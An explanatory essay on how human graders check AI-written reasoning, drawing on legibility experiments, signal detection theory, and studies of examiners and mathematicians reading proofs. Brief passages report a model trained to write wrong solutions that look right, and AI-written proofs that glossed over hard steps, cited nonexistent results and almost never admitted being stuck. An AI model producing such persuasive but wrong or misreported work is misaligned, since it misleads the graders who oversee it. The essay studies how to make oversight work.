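# What makes an AI-written justification efficiently checkable by a human grader

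## What does it mean for a justification to be efficiently checkable?

A justification is efficiently checkable if it lets a grader tell right answers from wrong ones reliably and quickly. The justification is the written reasoning a reader sees in support of a language model's answer, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that answer. The grader is the person who must decide whether the answer is right.

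A grader has one minute to check an AI's solution to the following problem. A pink frog weighs 50 pounds, the same as a blue beetle and a green toad. It is 10 pounds lighter than a yellow snake and 20 pounds heavier than a red bird. What is the total weight of a 20-pound container holding one of each animal? The AI finds that the bird weighs 30 pounds and the snake 60, writes in passing that the frog "is a green toad", and adds six numbers in one long string of partial sums to get 260. The answer is correct and the remark about the toad is only a wording mistake, but a grader who stops to puzzle over it may run out of time before checking the sum.

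Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this problem as a sample task for paid graders in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a study from the AI company OpenAI. In an early pilot, ten people had a minute per solution. In the main trial, 75 graders had 45 seconds and could not use scratch paper or calculators. In the instructions, the researchers told them to guess if time ran out and acknowledged that they might not manage to read everything. The main trial produced nearly 16,000 judgements.

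### Persuading, teaching, reporting and testing

A justification can do several jobs for its reader, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

It can persuade. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones and, by calculation from the published figures, 53% of the wrong ones. Among people who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer, the shares were 75% and 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That is a little harsh on their own numbers, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Still, the explanations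 gave no sign of helping anyone reject a wrong answer. (The five-point rise in false acceptances is itself too small, with 25 people in each condition, to tell from chance.)

A justification can teach, leaving the reader better at the next problem. Even a wrong solution can do this. The training material for AI tutors described in *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) pairs faulty solutions with corrections so that students can practise finding the fault. A terse, correct derivation may take seconds to check but teach almost nothing.

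A justification is faithful if it accurately reports how the model got its answer, and much research on explaining AI systems has aimed at this. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer. Its example is a maze. The AI draws a route from entrance to exit, and the person follows the line to check that it never crosses a wall. How the AI found the route makes no difference. The line is a certificate, an object that proves a result by a short check independent of the argument behind it. Colouring a map-like graph with three colours follows the same pattern, since finding a colouring may take exponential time but checking one takes a single pass over the edges.

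Fok and Weld also point out a limit of the maze analogy. A line drawn through a wall is not a valid solution, but the maze may still have one. Similarly, a failed justification does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong. They also restrict their argument to decisions about single cases; a faithful account may still help an engineer debug a system or predict where it will fail.

As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the person and the AI together did not do better. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who got the AI's recommendation and confidence score without an explanation. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the comparisons, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

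A justification is checkable if it lets a reader test whether the answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues call much the same property legibility. They distinguish it from explaining the model's reasoning, since a text can be legible without explaining that reasoning, or explain it without being legible. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) likewise exclude any reasoning hidden from the user and consider only whether what the grader sees leads to the correct verdict.

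### Word problems and the mistakes in them

Most AI-written justifications take the form of a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps ending in the answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that one of their models solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it answered directly. Developers adopted the format because it helps the model, so the text won't necessarily suit a grader.

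The problems came from GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe and colleagues built and many later trials of human checking have used. It contains about 8,500 school word problems, each requiring two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The problem writers also wrote the solutions, in ordinary sentences, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error serious enough to spoil them. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. Four times two dozen is eight dozen, or 96 cookies, and dividing by 16 gives six each.

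Suppose an experimenter changes the last step to divide by 12, so that everyone gets eight. This is an injected error, a mistake deliberately placed in a correct justification. The altered step's arithmetic is correct and the answer is a whole number, so only a grader who looks back at the problem will notice that the step should divide by 16 people, not 12.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of such altered GSM8K solutions, with nine kinds of error that include wrong calculations, missing steps, incorrect unit conversions and values that do not match the problem. Because the experimenters know where each mistake is, they can test localisation, which requires the grader to identify the faulty step as well as say that there is one. This matters because the pool held 450 wrong solutions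 and 50 right ones, so a grader who called every solution wrong would be right 90% of the time about whether it contained an error.

Natural errors are the ones a model makes by itself, like the wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' study. They are closer to what graders meet in practice, but somebody has to find and label them, and they have become scarce on GSM8K. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model fine-tuned on their training problems would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to solve 80% of the set. By December 2023, models with 1.3 billion parameters had reached 81.5% with the help of synthetic training data (*TinyGSM*). One way to get more errors is to collect them from weak models, as was done for the tutoring material in *From Solver to Tutor*. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained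 a model to write wrong solutions that look right. A grader's success at catching one of these kinds of error may be a poor predictor of success with the others, because finding a single altered number in a clean solution is a different task from finding a misconception that runs through the whole solution.

Solutions sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues warned. Kirchner and colleagues asked their graders to judge the whole solution, but defined a correct solution only by its final answer. So a grader who rejected a solution because of a real flaw in its reasoning would be counted as wrong if the final answer was right.

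### Counting a grader's mistakes

A grader who must accept or flag each item can produce four outcomes. Flagging a wrong item is a hit, and accepting one is a false acceptance. Flagging a correct item is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct acceptance. These terms treat flagging as the positive response. Palod, Kirchner, Zhu and their colleagues all treat acceptance as positive, so a "false positive" in their papers is a false acceptance here.

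The grader's sensitivity and acceptance bias together produce these outcomes. Sensitivity is how well the grader tells correct work from incorrect work, and acceptance bias is a general tendency to accept work whatever its quality. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who must pick out an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

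The theory starts from the idea that every item leaves some impression of wrongness, strong or faint. Wrong items leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the grader flags whatever passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. Bias is the position of the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

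d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the grader cannot tell right from wrong. With hits defined as above, a positive c means reluctance to flag, which is acceptance bias. Some papers omit the minus sign from the formula for c, and there a positive c means readiness to flag.

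Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why percent correct is an inadequate measure. He imagines two people taking a memory test in which they have seen half the faces before. One scores 84% and the other 74%, but both distinguish seen from unseen faces equally well, with a d′ of 2.0. The second scores lower only because they say "seen it" too readily. The calculation assumes that impressions of seen and unseen faces follow normal curves of equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption. Testing it requires graders to rate how sure they are.

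Suppose 100 justifications arrive and 10 are wrong. Grader A accepts all of them. Grader B reads each one for a minute, catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and mistakenly flags 9 of the 90 correct ones.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False acceptances | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Correct acceptances | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Percent correct | 90% | 89% |
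| d′ | 0 by convention | 2.12 |
| c | undefined | 0.22 |

When graders are scored by percent correct, the grader who did nothing scores highest. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same problem with a rater who blindly accepts the output of a model that is right 90% of the time. Their balanced verifiability score counters this by giving wrong answers as much weight as right ones.

For B, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a slight leaning towards acceptance. A's d′ can't be calculated directly because a rate of 0 has no finite z. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0. The most common correction for extreme rates replaces each 0 with half an item. This turns A's rates into 0.5 in 10 and 0.5 in 90, which gives A a d′ of about 0.9 even though A read nothing. The apparent sensitivity is an artefact of having nine times as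 many correct items as wrong ones. Wixted advises treating extreme rates as a sign of trouble in the experiment, and fixing that before correcting the numbers.

The results in this example depend heavily on the error rate, the share of items that are wrong. With B's hit and false-alarm rates held fixed, B overtakes A on percent correct once more than one item in nine is wrong. The error rate affects the time per error caught even more. B spends 100 minutes and catches 8 errors, or 12.5 minutes per error caught. If half the items were wrong, as in Palod and colleagues' study, the same grader would spend 2.5 minutes per error caught. If one in a hundred were wrong, it would take 125 minutes, assuming B stayed just as alert with so few errors to find. Trials with many planted errors therefore understate the time a grader will need to catch each error in a good model's output.

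The 12.5 minutes does not include rechecking B's flags. B flagged 17 items, 9 of them correctly, and someone has to look at all 17 again. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who learned to work this way, first going through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examining the suspicious ones with a high one. If each second look takes five minutes, B's batch takes another 85 minutes, and the time per confirmed error rises to about 23 minutes. A flag that names the faulty step should shorten the second look, which is a practical reason to care about localisation.

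Judging whether a justification is efficiently checkable takes at least three numbers: the time graders spend on it, how often they accept it when it is wrong, and how often they flag it when it is right. Minutes per error caught is not enough by itself. Suppose a Grader C skims each item in half a minute, catches 4 of the 10 errors, and raises the same 9 false alarms as B. B and C both spend 12.5 minutes per error caught, but C lets through six wrong answers and B lets through two.

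## What do examiners and mathematicians do when they check written reasoning?

Researchers have observed school examiners and research mathematicians, who both check written reasoning as part of their job. In most of these studies the readers thought aloud, and in some an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. None of them was checking an AI's work. Examiners also give partial credit, which a grader who can only accept or flag an answer cannot do. But both groups had to judge the reasoning from the page, without the writer present.

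### Fast and slow marking

An examiner works from a marking scheme, a set of written rules for which features of an answer earn or lose marks. Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, studied twelve experienced examiners of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England and Wales take at about sixteen. Six marked a mathematics paper and six a business studies paper. After marking three samples in silence, they marked a fourth while saying aloud whatever they would normally say to themselves. Suto and Greatorex found five strategies in the transcripts. One is making sure that a blank answer is blank, and the other four involve reading something.

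| Strategy | What the examiner does | When | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares a letter, number or word with the one in the scheme | The answer sits in a fixed place | Recognition, with no need to take in the meaning |
| Scanning | Searches the answer space for one detail | The detail could be anywhere | Recognition for a number or word, some understanding for a stage of working |
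| Evaluating | Judges whether what the candidate wrote is true or adequate | The meaning matters | Subject knowledge and sometimes rereading |
| Scrutinising | Reconstructs what the candidate was trying to do | The answer is unexpected or wrong | Rereading and a search for the fault |

One mathematics examiner only had to compare the candidate's 61.49 with the mark scheme's £69.70 to give no marks. Another read a page of percentages "all over the place" and had to work out that the candidate was dividing by trial and improvement, on a paper that allowed calculators. That attempt earned no method mark either, but it took more work to reject.

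Examiners usually slow down when an answer doesn't match the mark scheme. If the number in the answer space is right, the examiner awards the marks at once. If it is wrong, the examiner may look through the working for something to credit, and has to scrutinise an answer the scheme doesn't list because it could be a valid alternative. A grader of AI answers often has no correct answer to match against, so has to evaluate the reasoning from the start, and slows down further only when something looks odd. The grader therefore slows down for harmless oddities, such as the remark in Kirchner and colleagues' sample problem that the pink frog "is a green toad", but not for mistakes that read smoothly.

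In their overview of this research, *Investigating the judgemental marking process*, Suto, Crisp and Greatorex (2008) class matching as quick, intuitive judgement, evaluating and scrutinising as slow, reflective judgement, and scanning as either. These labels describe kinds of thinking rather than measured speeds, since the GCSE study did not time them. Examiners told Suto and Greatorex that slow judgements can become fast as a marker gains expertise or confidence, and several worried that some examiners had made this switch on particular questions before they were ready.

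Longer answers leave more room for the reader's own reactions. In *Researching the judgement processes involved in A-level marking*, Crisp (2007) had six examiners think aloud while marking two geography papers, one with short and medium-length answers and one with essays. They read or paraphrased each answer piece by piece, judging as they went, then weighed up the whole before settling on a mark. They also guessed what the candidate was like ("clearly not a very bright candidate") and how the rest would go, and did so more often with the essays. Thinking aloud barely changed their marks, which is some reassurance about the method.

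The examiners differed on 31 of the 42 kinds of behaviour that Crisp counted, mostly with no visible effect on how well their marks agreed. On each paper, though, one examiner gave marks out of line with the rest. These two showed fewer signs of reading, made fewer comparisons with other scripts and praised the answers less often. Two examiners are a small sample, and Crisp offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

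Some questions are also harder to mark accurately than others. In *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, Suto and Nadas compared expert markers with graduates who lacked their professional experience, using questions in mathematics and physics. They treated accuracy as depending on the marker's expertise and the demands of the task. The complexity of the marking strategy was the demand that mattered in their results. Markers were less accurate on questions where they had to evaluate or scrutinise than on those where they could match. A later study of A-level biology found the same association. In each subject, particular features of the questions were associated with both strategy and accuracy. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* adds the clarity of the mark scheme and the nature of the candidate's answer to the list of likely influences. The researchers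 had rated each question's complexity in advance, without observing how anyone marked it, so complexity may partly be a proxy for something else, such as how hard the question was for the pupils.

Suto and Greatorex suggest that marking schemes list as many valid answers as possible, or name the details to look for, so that examiners can match or scan where they would otherwise have to evaluate. Such a scheme takes more work to write but reduces the work for each examiner.

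### How mathematicians check a proof

Mathematicians check proofs without a marking scheme. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave eight mathematicians a set of arguments in number theory, a field none of them researched. He told them that students had written four of the arguments and that the other four were the kind a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Six of the eight finished checking all the student arguments in under ten minutes. Only two finished the harder four in the 45 minutes allowed.

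Seven of the eight mathematicians looked at an argument's structure before checking it line by line. They worked out which method of proof the writer was using, mainly from what the writer assumed. One of them, reading an argument that opened by assuming that n² was odd, looked down the page to see whether the writer also covered the even case. Another argument was supposed to show that n is a multiple of 3, but the writer wrote n as 3m in the second line. The mathematician saw that this assumed the conclusion and rejected the argument there. Checking the structure takes little effort, and if the argument fails, there is no need to read the rest.

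Weber counted 225 occasions on which a reader met a claim that could be right or wrong. On 122 of them the reader accepted it without comment. Readers rejected 20 claims and could not decide about six. That leaves 77 claims, about a third, that a reader doubted at first and then managed to justify. In 15 of these cases the mathematician constructed a small proof of the step, and in 33 gave an informal reason without working through the details. In 19 the reader relied on examples alone. (The remaining ten fitted no category.)

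One of the journal-style arguments included a passing claim that a number which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. Such a number is odd, so one mathematician squared a general odd number, 2k + 1, and got 4(k² + k) + 1, which always leaves remainder 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, saw only remainders of 1 and 0, tried 24 as well, and moved on. A reader of a different argument accepted a general claim about powers of 3 after checking one case.

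It is odd that mathematicians accept steps in a proof on the evidence of examples, since they would not accept a theorem that way. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn the examples into a proof, or may have settled for being fairly sure, but he did not ask them which. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) later argued that some mathematicians are sometimes highly convinced by examples or authority, and sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read.

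The work of checking an argument depends heavily on what the reader already knows. One mathematician in Weber's study said that in analysis, his own field, he had "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and could trust his sense of whether an argument would work, but in number theory he had to check every step.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians and described three ways of reading a published proof. Readers can trust that the referees have checked it, go through it line by line, or group long runs of lines into modules and ask whether the modules together would prove the theorem. One interviewee said that even as a referee he did not always follow every step. He looked for the main idea, and if that worked, he expected the details to work too.

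For line-by-line reading, Weber and Mejia-Ramos suppose that the reader attaches, perhaps unconsciously, a probability to each step being valid. The probability that the whole proof is valid is then the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a proof has 20 steps and the reader is 99% sure of each, the chance that they are all right is about 82%. If the reader is only 80% sure of one step, that chance falls to 66%, and the best use of the next few minutes is to examine that step. This calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent, which is reasonable for arithmetic slips but not for a misconception that affects the whole solution.

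P is the chance that every step is valid, but the conclusion may be true even if a step is not. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates that half of published proofs contain a logical error, although most published theorems are true. Reading by modules can explain this, because the main idea may be right even when a detail is wrong. Reading this way is therefore sensible for deciding whether to believe a result, but it is a poor way to find the line that contains the error, as some graders are asked to do.

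### What eye-tracking adds

People are sometimes wrong about how they read, and some of their checking may be too quick to put into words. Inglis and Alcock therefore recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short arguments (*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, 2012). Five of the arguments came from Weber's study or the work it drew on.

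Inglis and Alcock start from the idea of a warrant, the reason that justifies a step from earlier statements to the next one. Writers often leave warrants out, so the reader has to notice that a step needs one, work out what the writer had in mind, and decide whether it is sound. If mathematicians do this more than students, they should look back and forth between neighbouring lines more often.

Mathematicians moved between lines 78.8 times per proof on average and students 53.3 times, and most of the extra moves were between consecutive lines. Total reading times did not differ significantly. Both groups took roughly two minutes per proof, calculated from the published figures. Students spent 55% of their time on formulae and mathematicians 45%, but the actual time was about the same (370 seconds for students and 349 for mathematicians, over all six proofs). The percentages differed because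 the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where most of the logic is.

Data from one proof give weaker support for the idea that the extra movement was a search for warrants. The proof is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, but one of its lines is false. All 12 mathematicians rejected it, while 8 of the 18 students accepted it. Inglis and Alcock counted how often a reader went from a line to the one before and back again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a step needed a warrant than where it did not, and students did it 5.0 more times. However, six of the steps needed a warrant and only two did not. If the counts are raw totals, as they appear to be, readers who go back and forth more everywhere would show a larger difference without being any more selective.

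Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. Several of Weber's participants said that they did, and in a later survey 92% of mathematicians agreed that they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal first. In the eye-tracking study, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed, on average, before they first looked at the last line. Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the recordings and objected that averages hide the readers who reached the end early. Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming* (2013), replied that one early glance may be only a blink or a movement of the head. One mathematician's gaze reached the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return until 51%. Inglis and Alcock estimated that no one finished a real first read-through in much less than 30% of the time.

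Short proofs may not be worth skimming, so *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) repeated the test with research papers of 4 to 53 pages. Ten mathematicians each chose a paper they had been planning to read. None skimmed, defined as reaching the last third of the text within the first third of the time. They were reading to prepare a short review, not to find errors, but this may matter little. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between people reading to check a proof and people reading to understand it.

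The recordings are better evidence of what readers do than the survey is, and they suggest that a writer should not assume the reader has looked ahead. They are compatible with the structural check Weber observed, since a reader can often identify a proof's method from its opening lines.

### Filling gaps on the writer's behalf

A gap is an inference that the text leaves for the reader to supply. In one student argument from Weber's study, for example, the student writes n × n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n. The missing reason is that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors. All eight mathematicians supplied this reason themselves, then struggled to decide whether to credit the student with it, because they did not know whether the class had covered the theorem.

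Examiners do something similar when they scrutinise an answer. In one of Suto and Greatorex's business studies transcripts, a candidate unexpectedly named the finance director as a decision-maker. The examiner reasoned that a finance director can sometimes have such influence, looked for a reason in the answer, found "He deals with the finances", and gave both marks. This is charitable reading, since the examiner supplied most of the argument. It is appropriate in a school, where the mark is meant to reflect what the pupil understands, which may be more than they write.

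Teachers who read this way must be able to tell a missing reason from a bad one. Weber cites Knuth's interviews with 16 well-qualified high-school teachers, many of whom would accept flawed arguments as proofs. He also cites a study by Martin and Harel, who found that trainee primary teachers often judged an argument by its form. The trainees would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and reject valid ones written as paragraphs.

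Reading charitably also takes time, and readers do it selectively. Four of Weber's mathematicians said they were more willing to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that if he gave students the same benefit of the doubt as colleagues, he "would never get done grading".

A grader of an AI's answer has less reason to be charitable, because the grader is judging whether the answer is right, not what the AI understands. The grader can safely fill a gap by finding a reason and checking that it holds, but not by assuming that a reason exists because the writer seems competent. Inglis and Alcock point out that a reader can accept a step on any sound warrant, including one the writer never thought of, but to reject it for a bad warrant, the reader needs to know which one the writer intended. When a step has a gap, it is therefore harder to show that the step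 is wrong than to confirm that it is right, and a grader short of time has an incentive to let it pass.

### The cost of checking a step

Put together, these studies suggest a simple account of checking time. For each step that a reader does not accept on sight, there are four things to pay for:

time for a step = finding + recalling + testing + holding

Finding means working out which earlier statements a step depends on. Recalling means bringing to mind the rule that justifies the step. Testing means deciding whether that rule is sound, whether it applies here and whether the writer has carried it out correctly. Holding means keeping earlier results in mind, or going back for them after forgetting them. The time to check a step is roughly the sum of these four parts, and the time to check the whole justification is the sum over its steps. None of these studies timed the four parts separately,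 and a glance back at the previous line may serve two of them at once, so the sum is a way to account for the time rather than a measured law. It also excludes scrutinising, the time a reader spends on a step they cannot make sense of, which has no fixed limit.

To check the last step of the cookie problem from GSM8K, the reader finds the 96 cookies in the previous line and the 16 people in the question, recalls that sharing equally means dividing, and confirms that 96 ÷ 16 is 6. The injected error replaced 16 with 12, and the reader can catch it only by looking up the number of people in the question.

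A writer can reduce how much the reader has to find by saying where each quantity comes from, and how much the reader has to hold in mind by repeating an earlier result where it is needed. Cognitive load theory, which explains learning in terms of the limits of working memory, deals with demands of this kind. A writer can also reduce how much the reader has to recall by naming the rule, if the reader knows it. Inglis and Alcock similarly propose stating the warrants so that the reader only has to evaluate them. They add that a reader with nothing left to infer may pay less attention, and that details which help a weaker student may hinder a stronger one.

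How hard it is to test the steps of an argument depends mostly on the problem. A writer can break a large step into smaller ones, choose a different argument, or supply a certificate where one exists, but for a given argument somebody still has to decide whether each rule is true and applies. Clear wording helps little with this, as the false line in the proof about primes shows. The rule there is that every number which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The rule is written out in full, so the reader has nothing to find or recall. A reader who tests it on 5, 13 and 17 will see it hold each time, but it fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

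## How far do competent graders agree about the same argument?

To find out whether one format is easier to check than another, an experimenter compares graders' verdicts with a reference verdict. In GSM8K the reference is a number, and nearly all the numbers are right. A proof often has no such number, so the reference is an expert's verdict, and experts overlook errors and differ in how strict they are. Mistakes in the reference limit how good any format can look. If graders reach the true verdict with probability a, and the reference is wrong with probability e, independently of the graders, they match the reference with probability

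m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose graders are right 90% of the time with one format and 80% with another. If e is 5%, they score 86% and 77%, and a perfect grader scores 95%. If e is 20%, they score 74% and 68%, so the ten-point advantage appears as six points and takes more graders to detect.

### Mathematicians' standards for a valid proof

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, possibly because they could point to a fault, while the others had only failed to find one.

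Inglis and colleagues also showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. If they had just overlooked the problem, hearing about it should have changed more verdicts. Some may have been reluctant to back down, but the split between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests a difference in standards, since there is little reason to think applied mathematicians are worse at undergraduate calculus. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today have no single standard of validity.

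One argument can't show how common such disagreement is. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2019) reports that more than 98% agreed about three of them, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on examples. It also reports that 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one. At those rates, two mathematicians picked at random would agree about 53% of the time on the computer-assisted proof and 52% on the visual one, close to the 50% expected if they judged by tossing coins. The participants regarded both proofs as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

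The two studies are compatible if the calculus argument was borderline despite its elementary subject. But the near-unanimity that Weber and Czocher found covers only easy cases, namely sound proofs in a familiar style and an argument that any mathematician would recognise as no proof at all. A grader of AI answers more often has to judge an argument in a familiar style with an error in the middle, and we can infer little from their result about how far graders agree on such arguments.

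Graders who agree that a proof is flawed may still disagree about how much the flaw matters. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (Moore, 2016), four professors marked seven proofs, each out of ten. On five of the seven, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least three points, though any two graders would typically differ by less. The professors agreed that logical correctness and clarity were among the most important qualities of a proof, and gave little weight to notation, layout and grammar. They found it harder to judge how serious an error was and what the student had been thinking when making it. Only the seriousness of the error matters when grading an AI's answer.

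### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

In Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, nine mathematicians from one American university read proofs of three statements, each in a complete and a shortened version. The study changed the supposed author of a proof but not its wording. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, later reanalysed the interviews.

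The first statement is that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then n ends in 0, 4 or 6. In the complete proof, n² + 1 is odd "and so n is even", which means n ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. If n ends in 2 or 8, then n² + 1 ends in 5 and is not prime. The shortened version omits the words "and so n is even". Its reader goes straight from n² + 1 being odd to a list of five forms for n, and has to work out why the list contains no odd numbers. All nine could follow the proofs despite the omissions.

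The interviewers first said a colleague had presented these shortened proofs in a lecture, and asked whether the proofs were correct and how well they would teach the point. Then they presented the same text as a student's work and asked for a mark out of ten. Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's proofs and were more critical of the student's. One said she had read the colleague's version "with an assumption" that it would be correct. Another said she would welcome such a gap in a textbook, because it makes students think.

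Some graders also adjusted their standards to the student or the setting. One would have accepted the shortened second proof from a student of real analysis but not from a beginner. Three would have been more lenient in an exam than in homework. One was generous about the missing words on n being even, saying that nobody would write the rest "without understanding it".

The design exaggerates the effect of authorship to some degree. The proof was always attributed to a colleague first, and the interviewers asked for a mark only the second time. For two of the three statements, they also showed the complete proof beside the shortened one that second time. Rereading a proof beside a fuller version may make a reader stricter, whoever wrote it. Even so, eight of the nine mentioned the author's experience when explaining their judgements, so authorship probably accounts for part of the change.

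Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, found that in some situations both undergraduates and research mathematicians rated an argument as more persuasive when it came with an expert's name than when it was anonymous. They argue that the name matters only when the reader is already unsure about the argument. If so, authority matters most at gaps in the argument, where the reader has the least information to judge it by.

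A colleague usually omits what is too easy to be worth writing down, but a grader may not be able to assume the same of an AI. Mathematicians refereed AI-written proofs for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. In some, a key claim rested on unspecified "standard arguments" or on citations to papers that did not contain the result.

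Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) found similar faults in AI solutions to *IMProofBench*, a collection of research-level problems. Graders saw a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept in 10% of the solutions. The models often cited results that did not exist and almost never admitted they were stuck.

It is therefore unsafe to give an AI the benefit of the doubt that these mathematicians gave a colleague, and careful work elsewhere in the proof is no reason to trust the missing step. It is best to treat a gap as an unproved claim rather than an error. When Schmitt and colleagues had a second set of graders mark some of the solutions, a few marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a theorem it cited was real and applied to the problem.

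### Marking schemes, second markers and paired comparisons

A marking scheme can set in advance how many points graders should deduct for a fault. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used a separate scheme for each problem in ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts scored each solution from 0 to 7. An AI model wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and high-quality.

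One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its grading scheme divides the seven points among four stages of the argument. A solution with a flawed central lemma can score at most five, and one that fails to use the fact that two roots are different loses a point. A grader who notices either fault does not have to decide how serious it is. The experts could still give credit for a valid proof that took a different approach.

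Before the main grading, two experts graded 108 solutions separately, then discussed their differences and refined the grading rules. In the main set, more than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. When two scores were further apart, the experts had to discuss the solution until they agreed whether it was wrong, partly right, nearly complete or fully correct. The final scores should therefore be more consistent than the first ones.

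Ma and colleagues used grading schemes because they consider partial credit without them highly subjective and inconsistent. They didn't have experts grade without schemes, but they did compare AI graders with and without them. OpenAI's o3 came within a point of the experts' score 76.5% of the time when it had the scheme and a reference solution, and 49.5% of the time with neither. Part of the gain may come from using the same scheme as the experts, regardless of how good that scheme is. When the same model wrote new schemes from the same instructions, the figure dropped to 70.0%, though that difference could be due to chance.

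Agreement can be much lower when graders write their own rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts did this for business case studies before scoring the answers, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The rubrics are only part of the reason, because business cases are also more open-ended than competition proofs.

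A second grader can catch what the first one overlooked. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly for school-level competition problems. Thirteen judges, all of them former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, marked each proof correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

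0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives each judge an error rate, p, of about 5%. If the judges err independently, both would be wrong about only one proof in 400, so having two judges mark every proof and settling their disagreements correctly would remove nearly all the error.

However, an error that is hard for one expert to see is probably hard for another to see too. The average error rate is half the rate of disagreement plus the share of proofs on which both judges are wrong. If both judges were wrong on the same 5% of proofs, they could still agree 90.4% of the time, but the average error rate would be nearly 10%. For much of the project, the judges also had an AI-written summary of possible faults in each proof. They found it helpful, but it could have led two judges to focus on the same places and neglect others. The estimated error rate of 5% is therefore probably too low.

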